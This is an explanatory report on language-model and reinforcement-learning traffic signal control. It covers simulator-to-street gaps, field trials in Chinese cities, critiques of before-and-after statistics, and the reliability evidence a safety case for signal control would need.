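Remedies for failed detectors often made DQN slower. In 17 of the 40 combinations of network and failure rate, DQN was slower with each of the six remedies than with none. At the single junction in Tempe with a 50% failure rate, DQN averaged 155 seconds without a remedy and 233 with the best one. This happened even though the scoring rule favoured the remedies, since each remedy's score averaged its five best evaluations in SUMO, while plain DQN had only one evaluation.

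A higher failure rate did not always cause more delay. On the three-signal Cologne network, detector failures added 77 seconds of delay under DQN when each detector had a 5% chance of failing, but 14 seconds when the chance was 20%. Each setting used one random draw, so the result depends heavily on which detectors failed. A useful test for a particular junction would therefore disable each detector in turn.

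Remedies helped more often when readings were noisy or detection ranges were short. Across all the sensing tests, the remedy with the best median result was to estimate the true reading from the corrupted one. Methods that train the controller to ignore the corruption recovered less of the lost performance.

### Changed drivers, rules and goals

To simulate snow, the researchers cut the cars' acceleration from 2.6 to 0.5 m/s² and their normal braking rate from 4.5 to 1.5 m/s². At the single junction in Tempe, DQN's average travel time rose from 143 to 1,179 seconds. The fixed-time plan's average was 221 seconds in the same snow. Estimating the new vehicle settings and retraining the controller brought DQN's average down to 214 seconds.

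Weaker braking also requires a longer yellow light, but the travel times do not show this need. At the benchmark's top speed of 13.4 m/s, the standard formula gives a yellow of 5.5 seconds for the snow setting instead of 2.5 seconds.

US phase rules had one of the mildest effects, but both controllers kept making requests the rules did not allow. At the single junctions, DQN made 143 to 256 of them per hour. Even under the most flexible rule set, which allows every transition and limits only the length of each green, it made 143 per hour at one junction and 179 at the other. Many of the requests were therefore probably early rather than dangerous. Retraining under random rule sets reduced the added delay in most cases.

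Al Rafi and colleagues tested different goals by scoring the controllers on an objective that they had not trained on:

R = −Σ w_i φ_i,

where each φ_i is a cost, such as queues, emissions or near-collisions, and w_i is its weight. The safety version gives near-collisions a weight of 2 and queues 0.5. In every case, a controller trained for the usual goal scored worse than one trained directly on the new objective.

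A study that reports only travel time can miss a large difference in near-collisions between controllers. At the single junction in Tempe, travel time averaged 151.2 seconds with the original DQN controller and 150.9 seconds with a retrained version, but there were 255 rear-end near-collisions in an hour with the original and 454 with the retrained version. These counts come from simulated drivers and cannot be converted into numbers of injuries.

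A badly written goal can be worse than an incomplete one. The first version of the benchmark's fairness score penalised differences in how many cars each approach had served. A controller that gridlocked the junction scored better than a fair one, because it served equally few cars from every approach. A later version fixed this by adding a penalty for waiting time. An agency could easily make the same mistake by writing "treat all approaches equally" into a language model's prompt.

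### Which findings should carry over to language models

Sim2Signal did not test a language model, so its implications for language models have to be inferred. Max pressure helps with this inference because it is a fixed rule, not trained in a simulator. If both max pressure and the RL controllers perform worse when conditions differ from the simulator, the likely cause is late action or lost information, which would probably affect a language model too. If only the RL controllers perform worse, the cause is more likely their training.

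By this test, late commands should also cause harm at real signals. On the 16-signal Tempe network, a 20-second delay raised average travel time under max pressure from about 100 seconds to 582. The size of the effect is uncertain for language models because the benchmark tested no delay under 20 seconds, and most reported response times at signals are under 10 seconds. The remedy should also work at real signals, where software could forecast the queues for when the model's answer will take effect and put those numbers in the prompt.

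Dead detectors should also be a problem. With a 5% detector failure rate on the three-signal Cologne network, max pressure's result rose from about 70 seconds to 1,257, probably because a lane that always reports zero never builds up pressure. A language model told to serve the longest queue has the same weakness. A maximum wait in the rule layer would protect drivers in that lane, whichever controller is in use.

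DQN's collapse in Bullhead City with 100-metre detection probably does not carry over to language models. Max pressure took 123 seconds there, compared with 2,333 for DQN, so the detectors still supplied enough information to run the junction. A general language model might also cope, since a count of seven queued cars means the same thing whatever the detector's range. This is less certain for a model fine-tuned in one simulator, because LLMLight fell behind max pressure in the CuraLight tests when the junctions and green times changed.

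One possible advantage of language models over the RL controllers in the benchmark is that engineers can describe new conditions to them in words. Engineers can state in the prompt that it is snowing, that commands take effect after 20 seconds, or that a certain phase is not allowed to follow the current one. Researchers would need to test whether this improves the model's choices, ideally by running the same model on the same traffic with and without the extra sentence.

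The two RL controllers agreed fairly well. After the best remedy, their added travel times were within a factor of two of each other in 76% of cases. But both are neural networks trained by trial and error in CityFlow, so their agreement is weak evidence about a system that works from text.

Sim2Signal also leaves out pedestrians, and it never combines gaps of different types. Within the sensing type, some tests combine noise, short range and dead detectors, and DQN's median loss in those was 252 seconds. A real junction may have a dead detector, a slow connection and snow at the same time, and these gaps could interact. For example, a method like Delayed-Q predicts future queues from current readings, so a dead detector would spoil the prediction.

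### A language model with a broken sensor

The most direct evidence on language models comes from *LLM-Assisted Light* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2024), which tested GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, in SUMO. The system gives the model ten tools. Some report the layout, queues and current phase, one reports accidents and emergency vehicles, and another returns the phase that UniTSA, an RL controller, would choose. The model calls tools until it has enough information, then selects a phase.

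One test used a network of 18 junctions in Shanghai, with traffic volumes that the researchers counted from video. At any moment there was a 10% chance that a sensor failed and all vehicle data from one direction disappeared. The paper reports 20.4% less waiting under the language-model controller than under UniTSA, the best RL controller in this test. However, the waiting times in its results table are 82.6 and 103.0 seconds, a reduction of 19.8%.

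A comparison with a similar test without outages is more informative. Both tests measured ambulances as well as ordinary traffic. These are average travel times in seconds:

| Controller | Sensors working | Sensor outages | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webster (conventional) | 538.6 | 548.5 | +2% |
| Max pressure | 462.0 | 538.5 | +17% |
| UniTSA (RL) | 398.4 | 474.9 | +19% |
| GPT-4 Turbo without tools | 493.6 | 496.5 | +1% |
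| GPT-4 Turbo with tools | 411.8 | 438.4 | +6% |

UniTSA was slightly faster than the full system when the sensors worked and clearly slower when they failed. The version without tools was hardly affected by the outages, but it was slower than UniTSA even then. The full system's good performance with working sensors may therefore come largely from UniTSA's advice, and its tolerance of outages from the language model. A controller can tolerate outages and still perform poorly, since Webster's method also slowed only a little when sensors failed but was the slowest of the five.

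In the paper's worked example, a failed sensor reports an occupancy of −100%, which the model identifies as impossible. UniTSA advises serving the left turns, but the model chooses the through phase because traffic is heavy in the opposite direction and may also be heavy where the sensor failed. The model also recommends inspecting the sensor.

This reasoning is sensible, but the fault was easy to detect. A one-line script could reject a negative occupancy and substitute the last valid reading or a typical value for that time of day. Wang and colleagues describe no such repair for the rival controllers, so the test does not show that a language model is needed. It also does not cover the silent failures in Sim2Signal, where a dead detector outputs a plausible zero. To detect such a failure, a model would need enough lane history in its prompt to recognize that a normally busy lane had been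 empty for an unusually long time.

The system also did well with roadblocks, averaging 435.7 seconds on the Shanghai network, compared with 467.3 for UniTSA. The tool reported to the model that an accident had blocked an exit, so the test measures how well the model uses a correct report, not whether it can detect the blockage.

All these tools take time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that frequent calls to the language model delay its decisions. More tool calls can narrow the observation gap while widening the action gap, and late action did the most harm in Sim2Signal.

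### Steps between the simulator and the street

Engineers do not have to go straight from a benchmark to live traffic. Four intermediate steps replace parts of the simulation with real ones:

| Step | What becomes real | What remains simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated site model | Layout, demand, signal plan | Drivers, detectors, equipment |
| Controller software in the loop | The logic that accepts or refuses commands | Drivers, detectors, hardware |
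| Hardware-in-the-loop test | The controller and its timing | Drivers and detectors |
| Shadow running | Traffic, detectors, communications | The effect of the model's choices |

A calibrated site model copies one junction, with its measured traffic and its own signal plan. *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, the 2021 study whose logic unit protects the pedestrian green, uses such a model. According to Al Rafi and colleagues, practical systems like this combine calibrated models, real demand data, estimates to replace faulty detector readings, and permitted signal programs. They note that it is hard to tell which measure helped because developers test them all together at one site.

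Calibration also covers only the quantities that engineers compare with field data. A traffic model that matches average travel times may still have drivers who brake too gently or start too fast. Engineers can partly check for this by calibrating on data from some days and testing on others, and by comparing speeds at the start of yellow as well as travel times.

The next step is to connect the learned controller to the software that runs the junction. LemgoRL, a training tool from 2021, simulates a real junction together with the logic of its working controller. A model trained or tested there is subject to the junction's actual minimum green times and permitted transitions instead of a researcher's summary of them. This step can also expose faults in the software, such as the swapped clearance table that Gao and Liu found in Open Controller.

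In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a physical signal controller runs against simulated traffic. The simulator sends the controller detector calls as if cars had arrived, and the controller's greens and reds determine when the simulated cars move. *Enabling Real-Time Phase Control in Traffic Signal Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Zhang, Zachár and colleagues, May 2026) deals with this set-up, and Al Rafi and colleagues cite it as an example of testing on commercial controllers.

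In tests with a physical signal controller, the controller's clock keeps running while the language model generates its answer, so engineers can measure how long a request takes to change the lights. If the set-up includes the cabinet's conflict monitor, they can also send illegal commands and record how the monitor responds. These tests run in real time, so a thousand one-hour runs on one controller would take about 42 days. It therefore makes sense to search for problems in fast simulation first and repeat only the most revealing cases on hardware.

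In shadow running, the model receives live data from a working junction and recommends signal changes, but the existing controller still runs the signal. This poses no risk to road users. Software logs each recommendation with its arrival time, so engineers learn how often real detectors fail, how many recommendations arrive late, and how many are illegal. They can also review the moments when the model's recommendation differed from the existing controller's choice.

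At 103 decisions an hour, four weeks of shadow running at one junction produce about 69,000 answers. If none is illegal and the answers can be treated as independent, the 95% upper limit on the rate of illegal requests is about 4 in 100,000, or one every nine days at that junction. Four weeks in June would provide little evidence about performance in snow, and an update to the model would make the old log less relevant.

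The main weakness of shadow running is that the model's choices never affect the traffic it is given. Suppose it advises ending the main road's green at 8:00, but the existing controller extends it by 20 seconds. The side-street queue in the next prompt is then longer than it would have been under the model's control. After a few such disagreements, the log records traffic that the model would not have produced. Engineers can replay the recorded arrivals in the calibrated site model to estimate what would have happened, but that estimate again depends on simulated drivers.

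## What deployments on real streets have reported

Language models are used with real traffic signals in China, but in the deployment that researchers have described most fully, the model mainly drafts timing plans for people to approve. Press reports from Beijing and Shanghai describe much larger systems but do not make clear how much of the work a language model does.

| Deployment | Software | How it affects the lights | Comparison |
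|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed Chinese city, 10 junctions | Traffic-R1, a language model | Drafts plans that experts approve; makes live changes only in incidents | Manual planning, in alternating weeks |
| Haidian district, Beijing, 19 junctions | A "large model" and other algorithms | Generates plans and lengthens greens | Earlier conditions at 13 of the junctions |
| Chaoyang district, Beijing, 62 junctions | Five software agents | Generates and issues plans | Earlier conditions |
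| Shanghai, over 1,800 junctions | A "large model", later an "agent" | Adjusts signals and recommends road changes | Earlier conditions |

### Traffic-R1 as a planner

Traffic-R1 has 3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so it is small enough to run on one graphics card. In *Traffic-R1*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) built it in two stages from Qwen2.5-3B, a general model. They first collected 3,000 descriptions of traffic. For each description, a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested a phase, SUMO simulated the effect on speed, and two traffic experts reviewed the suggestion. If it failed, they chose the phase themselves. Traffic-R1 earned a reward for naming the phase that came out of this review in the required format. In the second stage, it controlled simulated traffic, and the reward depended on how the traffic responded.

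In the simulator, Traffic-R1 picks a new phase every 20 seconds, and average travel times were 1.5% to 7.3% shorter than under max pressure. Its role on real streets is different. The paper's main text describes the model as controlling ten junctions, but the appendix calls direct, fully online control "infeasible in public infrastructure" because of regulation and safety requirements.

For routine traffic, a conventional forecasting program uses 30 days of data to predict the next day's flow. Traffic-R1 turns the forecast into a draft timing plan, and experts at the traffic authority review it before it takes effect. The model can change the signals live only in response to incidents, under expert supervision. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (Jonnala, 2025) traces how research moved from assistants for engineers to models that choose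 phases directly. By contrast, Traffic-R1's developers trained it as a controller, but the city uses it mainly as an assistant.

The field results cannot confirm the simulator results, because a model that is good at choosing the next phase from live queues may be mediocre at writing a signal plan for the next day, or vice versa.

The ten junctions are in a central commercial district, 600 to 800 metres apart, and serve more than 55,000 vehicles a day. During the morning and evening peaks, each plan must include a pedestrian phase, which the standard benchmark lacks. The trial lasted six weeks, with Traffic-R1's plans and manual plans alternating weekly:

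| Measure | Manual | Traffic-R1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average queue | 34.5 | 31.3 | −9.3% |
| Maximum queue | 50.3 | 48.1 | −4.4% |
| Working hours | 2+ | 0.5+ | about −75% |

The abstract gives more cautious figures for the gains, over 5% for queues and about half for operator workload. Zou and colleagues repeat these figures in the version they published in July 2026.

Because the two methods alternated by week at the same junctions, the choice of sites cannot explain the difference, and a slow seasonal trend would affect both about equally. But each method ran for only three weeks. Even if all three Traffic-R1 weeks had shorter queues than all three manual weeks, chance alone would produce that ordering one time in 20.

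The trial also tested the forecast, language model and expert review together. Unless the manual planners had the same forecast, some of the gain may have come from the forecasting program. A third set of weeks, in which an ordinary optimiser turned the forecast into a plan, would have isolated the language model's contribution.

The large saving in labour affects safety because expert review is the main safeguard in this design. If the half hour is a daily figure for all ten junctions, the experts spend about three minutes on each. That is long enough to notice a missing phase but perhaps not a pedestrian clearance that is two seconds short, so software should check clearance times. The share of drafts that experts rejected or corrected would be more informative here than the change in queues.

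Expert supervision matters even more for incidents. In a test with 200 written incidents, Traffic-R1's choice matched the traffic managers' recorded response in 85% of cases, compared with 93% for DeepSeek-R1. Some of the recorded responses are debatable, so a mismatch is not always an error. For example, the response counted as correct is the east–west phase after an accident in the eastbound lane, but the north–south phase after vehicles spin out in the westbound lane. Still, about 30 mismatches in 200 is a lot, because incidents are the one situation in which the model can change live signals.

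Zou and colleagues say they could not study in detail how invented facts destabilise the system at scale, or how drivers respond to it. They cite the small deployment, restrictions by traffic agencies, and the cost of long trials. The six weeks therefore provide some evidence about queues but no estimate of how often faults occur.

Three of the seven researchers, including the lead author, list an affiliation with PCITECH, which sells traffic systems. PCI Technology's *PCI Accelerates Overseas Expansion* (2026) announces smart-transport agreements with partners in Brazil and Morocco. The researchers might never have gained access to working junctions without a vendor. But the company benefits from a good result, and outsiders cannot easily check the result because the paper does not name the city.

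### What "large model" means in Beijing and Shanghai

Chinese reports on AI signals often use the term 大模型 ("large model"), which covers more than language models, though many readers will assume it means one. EMSD's *Traffic Light Defacement Detection System*, a trial listed by a Hong Kong government department, uses a large computer-vision model to spot faulty traffic lights. Shenzhen Urban Transport Planning Center's *多模式AI调控业务引擎* describes a traffic-management product that combines "large models" with "small models".

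Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai launches its first AI model for urban traffic* (2025) calls Tongda a language model. A state-owned company developed it to answer experts' questions and support decisions on management platforms. This does not show that the signal system of Shanghai's traffic police, a separate project, uses Tongda or any other language model.

Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) reports that a large model in Haidian analyses flow, queues and congestion and generates about 200 timing plans within 50 seconds. The system automatically lengthens the green by 1 to 15 seconds when a junction is congested. Gong's *AI Agent Makes Traffic Lights Smarter* (2026) names the firm behind the system, ZKBRAIN, and attributes the signal control to "proprietary algorithms" without mentioning a language model.

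A calculation that takes up to 50 seconds is too slow to decide whether a 30-second green should continue, so a faster program probably handles the extensions while the large model works on plans. The large model could be a language model, since one running many requests in parallel could write four short plans a second. An ordinary optimiser could also work that fast, so the speed doesn't show which one was used.

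The Chaoyang system has the clearest line of control over the signals. Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026) describes five agents from the vendor Qianfang Technology. One looks for more than 30 kinds of traffic event and analyses their causes, another generates timing plans, and a third sends the plans to the signals. The other two coordinate and evaluate the work. If no person approves the plans before they are sent, this software has more control over the signals than Traffic-R1 does. However, "agent" is no more specific than "large model", since it can mean a language model that uses tools or any program that carries out a task without step-by-step instructions.

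The Shanghai police's congestion model seems more likely to be a language model. *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (Shanghai Observer, 2026) reports that police trained it on more than 950,000 "pieces of professional knowledge", with input from officers and signal experts. Training on written expertise would suit a language model, but the article's description is too vague to be sure.

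The Shanghai system's authority also varies by task. A police official quoted in Xinhua's *疏通城市“经络”，“AI”这样缓解超大城市拥堵* (2026) said that the earlier large model could only produce automatic signal adjustments, while the newer agent also proposes changes to lanes and to the grouping of signals. The software only advises on new lanes, since people have to decide on and build them.

### Why before-and-after figures mislead

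At 13 of the Haidian junctions, in the Sidaokou area, average speed rose by about 21% after the AI system started, and the congestion index fell by about 19%. Beijing Daily doesn't give the periods compared or any figures for junctions without the system. People's Daily Online's *北京の交差点19ヶ所にAI搭載の信号機投入 渋滞指数が約19％下降* (2026), in Japanese, gives the same figures and attributes them to the state broadcaster CCTV. The matching reports are not evidence of separate measurements.

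The two percentages may also describe the same result. Many congestion indexes divide actual travel time by travel time on empty roads, so a 21% rise in speed would by itself lower such an index by 17% (1 − 1/1.21).

The larger problem is the lack of a comparison with similar junctions that kept their old signals. Suppose speed at the 13 junctions rises from 20 km/h in the month before the change to 24.2 km/h in the month after, a gain of 21%. If speed at similar junctions with the old signals rises from 20 to 23 km/h over the same period because nearby roadworks have ended, the new system accounts for about 1.2 km/h of the gain, or 6% of the original speed.

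A city that treats its worst junctions can measure a gain even if the treatment has no effect. If 100 junctions all have a long-run average speed of 25 km/h, and their weekly averages vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2 km/h, the ten slowest in any one week will average about 21.5 km/h. New signals at those ten would appear to raise speeds by 16%, because the average would return to about 25 km/h the next week anyway. The effect is normally smaller in practice, because real junctions differ in their long-run averages and cities usually measure for longer than a week. Random assignment, which Retting and Chapline used in their trial of yellow and all-red times, avoids the problem.

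Even a real improvement may owe little to a large model. Beijing Daily compares the Haidian system with a fixed plan that runs unchanged all day. Actuated control, which also extends greens, can beat such a plan too. People's Daily's *人工智能让红绿灯更聪明* (2026), on Beijing's AI signal pilot, opens with drivers who no longer wait at a red while the cross street is empty. Signals with ordinary detectors can prevent that wait too. ITU's *Beijing’s autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People’s Republic of)* describes AI signals in Tongzhou, another Beijing district, that use cameras and detectors to switch between single-junction control, green waves and regional coordination, and nothing in that design requires a language model.

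The Chaoyang results depend on which trips are counted. Outside rush hour, a round trip past 58 signals on Chaoyang Road used to involve 18 or 19 stops and now involves 7 or 8. Across the main roads with the new green waves, stops fell by 25.2%, and average delay at the major junctions fell by 15% or more. A fair comparison would also include waits on side streets, because a green wave works partly by fixing when the main road gets a green light, which can make drivers and pedestrians on side streets wait longer.

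Shanghai has published speed figures at three points in 2026, the latest from Zhou (2026), in *上海公安通过科技赋能精细分配通行资源*:

| Change in average speed | January | July | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| At individual junctions | +12.9% (360 junctions) | +4.1% (over 1,200) | +11.9% (over 1,800) |
| On key roads | – | +14.3% (15 roads) | +13.4% (21 roads) |
| In core areas | – | +12% (5 areas) | +10.6% (6 areas) |

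The results for junctions are hard to reconcile if they are simple averages against the same starting point. If the first 360 junctions kept their 12.9% gain, the roughly 840 that joined by July gained only 0.3% on average. The overall figure could then reach 11.9% in December only if the newest 600 gained about 27%, or if the older ones improved sharply within five months. A change in the method or the comparison period seems more likely. Readers could get very different impressions of the system depending on which of the three figures is quoted.

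Around Changhai Hospital, in the same city, the reported gain in speed depended heavily on the area measured. At a junction near the hospital, police introduced a tidal lane, which changes direction with the rush hour, and speed rose from 17.5 to 26.4 km/h, or about 51%. Across 20 junctions in the surrounding 1.7 square kilometres, which police coordinated as a group, speed rose by 13.2% while traffic volume rose by 14.9%, according to navigation data.

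The second figure is the better evidence because it covers the whole area. A measurement at one junction can improve because the queue has moved to the next. Traffic volume also rose, so lighter traffic cannot explain the higher speeds. However, the figure has no comparison area, and it does not separate the effect of the signals from that of the other changes around the hospital. Xinhua also notes that Shanghai's officers, freed from adjusting lights by hand, now do more enforcement on the street, which could affect both speeds and crashes.

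### Zero deaths at 100 junctions

In July 2026, a Beijing News Radio headline seemed to credit AI with saving lives. *北京AI大模型管理红绿灯，上半年重点路口零亡人事故* (2026) translates roughly as "Beijing AI large model manages traffic lights, zero fatal accidents at key junctions in first half of year".

According to the article, Beijing's transport commission counted no fatal crashes at 100 key junctions across the city in the first six months of the year, and reported that 95% of riders of bicycles and other non-motor vehicles there wore helmets. The article also reports that the city had used a large AI model for signal control for the first time. It doesn't connect the AI signals to the crash or helmet figures, or identify which of the 100 junctions, if any, had them.

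The dates and numbers limit how large the overlap could be. *北京红绿灯用上AI大模型！试点区域通行体验明显改善* (2026), on Beijing Daily's website, places that first use of a large model at the 13 Sidaokou junctions. The overlap is largest if the 100 junctions included all 19 in Haidian, with AI control from 1 January, and all 62 in Chaoyang, with AI control from the start of June, the month the rollout began there. In that case, AI controlled the signals for 19 × 6 + 62 = 176 of the 600 junction-months. Neither system was therefore in control for at least 424 of the 600 junction-months without deaths, or about 71%.

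The absence of fatal crashes could also be due to chance. If a typical key junction averages one fatal crash every 50 years, a group of 100 would have none in about 37% of half-year periods, even if nothing changed. The article gives no figure for the same junctions in 2025, so readers cannot tell whether deaths fell. Helmets might also explain why some crashes were not fatal.

The same week's coverage did report that crashes fell by 30% and traffic violations by 22.7% at the Changchun Street junction in Xicheng district, but the changes there were conventional. The authorities removed a contraflow lane, widened the cycle lane and improved the signals for left turns. This is another uncontrolled before-and-after comparison, and the article does not attribute the improvement to AI.

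### Conflict alerts and missing fault reports

The reports from these cities contain one figure that resembles a surrogate safety measure. According to Zhou, a monitoring system at the junction of Songhu Road and Zhengtong Road in Shanghai used to issue more than 300 alerts a day in the evening peak for conflicts between motor vehicles and cyclists or other light vehicles. After the changes, it issued a little over 20.

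The AI agent identified two causes of congestion, a cycle lane that was too narrow and poor coordination between the signals along Songhu Road. It recommended widening the lane and stopping right-turning cars when the queue of cyclists grew long. The traffic police then drew up a plan that also starts clearing the queue at the next junction 12 seconds before the Zhengtong Road junction releases its traffic.

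A fall of more than 90% is too large to be ordinary variation, and the street changes plausibly explain it. The wider lane separates cyclists from cars in space, and the right-turn signal separates them in time. This may well be a real safety gain, and it is a good example of using AI software as an adviser. But it provides almost no evidence about letting a model control signals, since much of the improvement could come from the wider lane and the new signal. It is also unclear how closely the alerts correspond to near-collisions. If the system issues an alert whenever a cyclist leaves the marked lane, widening the lane reduces alerts even if everyone rides as before.

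None of the Beijing and Shanghai reports describes a malfunction. A 2026 Beijing News commentary on the Chaoyang system, *“AI交警”上岗，提升通行效率也是治堵良策*, warns that equipment faults, extreme weather or a network outage could disrupt it, and calls for plans to switch quickly back to conventional control. It cites no case of such a disruption.

The lack of reported faults is weak evidence of reliability. Most of the information comes from police, officials and vendors who were presenting a success and would seldom hear of a minor fault. If a plan arrived late or a sensor failed and the junction kept its old timing, drivers would notice nothing unusual. Operators could find these faults in the system's logs, but a newspaper could report them only if someone released the logs.

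## What an assurance case would need

Before a city connects a language model to its traffic signals, someone has to decide how much evidence of safety is enough. Engineers in other safety-critical fields present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use and location. That evidence often includes a long test without failures, but such a test usually proves less than people expect.

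### How much a perfect test proves

Suppose each decision fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n decisions in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

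p ≈ 3/n.

If a controller completes n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is no higher than 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, n trials without a failure would happen less than one time in 20.

A one-hour benchmark run with 12 junctions and a decision every 35 seconds contains about 1,234 decisions. If none of them fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/1,234, or 0.24%. A city with 1,000 such signals makes about 2.5 million decisions a day. A test with no failures is therefore consistent with anywhere from zero to about 6,000 failures a day across the city.

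The same rule gives the amount of testing needed to reach a target:

| Target for 1,000 signals | Failure-free decisions needed | Computing time at 2 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Under one failure a day | 7.4 million | 171 days |
| Under one failure a month | 222 million | 14 years |
| Under one failure a year | 2.7 billion | 171 years |

With 1,000 copies of the model running in parallel, even the last test would take only about two months. A single failure would raise the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. But if engineers then corrected the model, they would have to restart the count, because it would be a new model.

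Decisions in one run are not independent, so the limit is weaker than it appears. A queue carries over from one decision to the next, and a model that misreads one junction's layout may do so all hour. A common correction divides the number of decisions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With 103 decisions per junction and a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,234 decisions count as about 110 independent ones, and the limit rises to 2.7%. If the model either works all hour or fails all hour at each junction, the run counts as only 12 trials and the limit is 22%. Replaying the same traffic file a hundred times would not help much, because it mostly repeats the same situations.

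Unrepresentative traffic does more damage, since extra testing cannot repair it. Let u be the share of decisions on the street that occur in conditions absent from the test. The model might fail in all of them, so the upper limit on the street is about

3/n + u,

and it stays above u however large n becomes. Suppose dead detectors, snow and street festivals account for 1% of decisions, the test included none of them, and the model fails in half of these cases. The city would then have about 12,000 failures a day from those conditions alone.

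The count also includes only failures that software can recognise. A lawful green towards a blocked exit would normally pass as a success.

### The limits of testing for very high reliability

Aircraft engineers often work to a target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method avoids this problem. Models that extrapolate from the falling rate of bugs during development also need far too much testing to support such a claim.

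Redundancy does not solve the problem either. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail independently, both fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and showing that two programs fail independently at such low rates would take about as much testing as the original claim. The problem is probably worse when one call to a language model checks another call to the same model.

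Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Someone who has watched a system run for time t without a failure, and has no other information about it, should put the chance of a further failure-free time s at roughly

t/(t + s).

After four perfect weeks, the chance of another four is about 50%, and the chance of a perfect year is about 7%. More confidence requires other evidence, such as a proof, a good design process or experience with similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini found that none of these sources could support a claim of the reliability that aircraft software needs.

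Traffic signals arguably do not need to meet aircraft safety targets. To show a rate below one dangerous failure per ten million junction-hours, a city would need 30 million junction-hours without such a failure, which 1,000 junctions would accumulate in 3.4 years. This is feasible for conventional equipment that stays the same for a decade. But a language model is unlikely to stay the same for 3.4 years, and the city would have the evidence only after switching the model on everywhere.

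A better reply puts the demanding claim on a simpler component. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*, studied systems in which a complex channel works alongside one simple enough that it may contain no faults at all. Applied to signals, their result is

V ≤ q × f,

where V and q are again the rates of illegal signal changes and illegal requests, and f is the probability that the rule layer contains any fault. Multiplying is legitimate here without the independence that Butler and Finelli doubted, because f describes confidence in a fixed program and not how often that program fails.

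Suppose engineers estimate from shadow running that q is at most 4 in 100,000, and are 99% sure that the rule layer has no faults. Multiplying q by the 1% chance of a fault gives at most 4 in 10 million, or about one illegal change a day in the city of 1,000 signals. That figure is an average over a 99% chance that no illegal change ever gets through and a 1% chance of up to about 100 a day. More effort on checking the rule layer would therefore be more useful than another million simulated decisions by the model.

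Gradual deployment also helps. *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) shows how a short period of safe use can justify moderate confidence in the next short period, if there is already some reason to believe the system is safe. A city could begin with ten junctions, where a rare fault would probably harm nobody in the first month, and expand as the record of safe operation grew.

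### A case for a model that picks phases

In the first design, the model picks the next signal phase at the junction of the main road and the side street. A rule layer enforces the transition rules, and an ordinary conflict monitor checks the lamps. The overall claim could be that no group of road users faces a higher risk of injury than under the junction's current actuated control. The claim should cover each group separately, because a fall in car crashes could otherwise hide a rise in pedestrian injuries.

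| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Can a simulator supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| No request from the model can cause a forbidden signal change | Tests of every ordered pair of phases and thousands of deliberately illegal requests | Partly: it can send the requests, but the real controller and monitor have to respond |
| The rule layer holds the right times for this junction | Measured speeds, slopes and distances, and two independent calculations | No |
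| Everyone who requests a green gets one within a set time | Inspection of the code that sets the maximum wait, and runs with odd demand and dead detectors | Mostly |
| The model's lawful choices do not cause more crashes | Counts of phase changes and blocked exits, near-misses on video, a field trial | Only the counts |
| Late, missing and unusable answers lead to actuated control | Deliberate delays and disconnections while the clock keeps running | Partly: the real network and controller determine the delays |
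| Conditions on the street resemble those in the tests | Detector logs and shadow running in every season | No |

The argument that a rule layer makes any model safe applies only to the first two claims. The fourth is the hardest to support, because it depends on how people react to signals that are individually lawful.

A field trial could test the fourth claim if enough junctions took part. Detecting a rise from five crashes a year to six would take decades at a single junction. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, a trial needs about 86 junction-years with the model and the same number without it. A one-year trial would therefore need about 172 junctions, somewhat more than the 122 in Retting and Chapline's trial of signal timings. Differences between junctions would increase the number needed, while using each site's earlier crash records would help reduce it. Injuries to pedestrians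 are rarer, so a trial of this size could still miss a substantial increase in them.

A city cannot run such a trial until the other five claims give it grounds to think that the model is reasonably safe. The trial would start with a rule for stopping early, for example if near-misses at the model's junctions rose well above those in the comparison group.

### A case for a model that edits timing plans

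In the second design, the model drafts changes to the timing plan that the local controller will run, software checks each draft, and an engineer approves it. The main safety question is then whether each finished plan is safe. Software can inspect all the signals in a 90-second cycle before the plan goes live, so no one has to predict how the model will respond to a prompt it has never received.

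| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Can a simulator supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot change yellow, all-red, minimum green or pedestrian clearance | Attempts to change them through the model's own account | No |
| The checking software stops every plan that breaks a rule | Thousands of plans with planted errors | No traffic simulation needed |
| The plan does what the engineer asked for | Comparison with plans that other engineers wrote from the same request | No |
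| The plan suits the traffic | Runs over many days of recorded demand at this site | Yes, after calibration |
| Engineers notice bad drafts that pass the software check | Planted errors in ordinary drafts, and a count of those caught | No |
| Staff can restore the old plan quickly | Timed drills | No |

The claim that human reviewers will catch a model's errors is easy to assume but seldom tested. If engineers catch all 30 errors planted in a test, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, by the rule of three. The best model in the Chat2SPaT test got about one plan in twelve wrong. If engineers missed 10% of those faulty plans, about one plan in 120 would reach the street with a mistake, or about eight a year in a city that changes 1,000 plans annually. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but engineers who rarely find one may also check less carefully.

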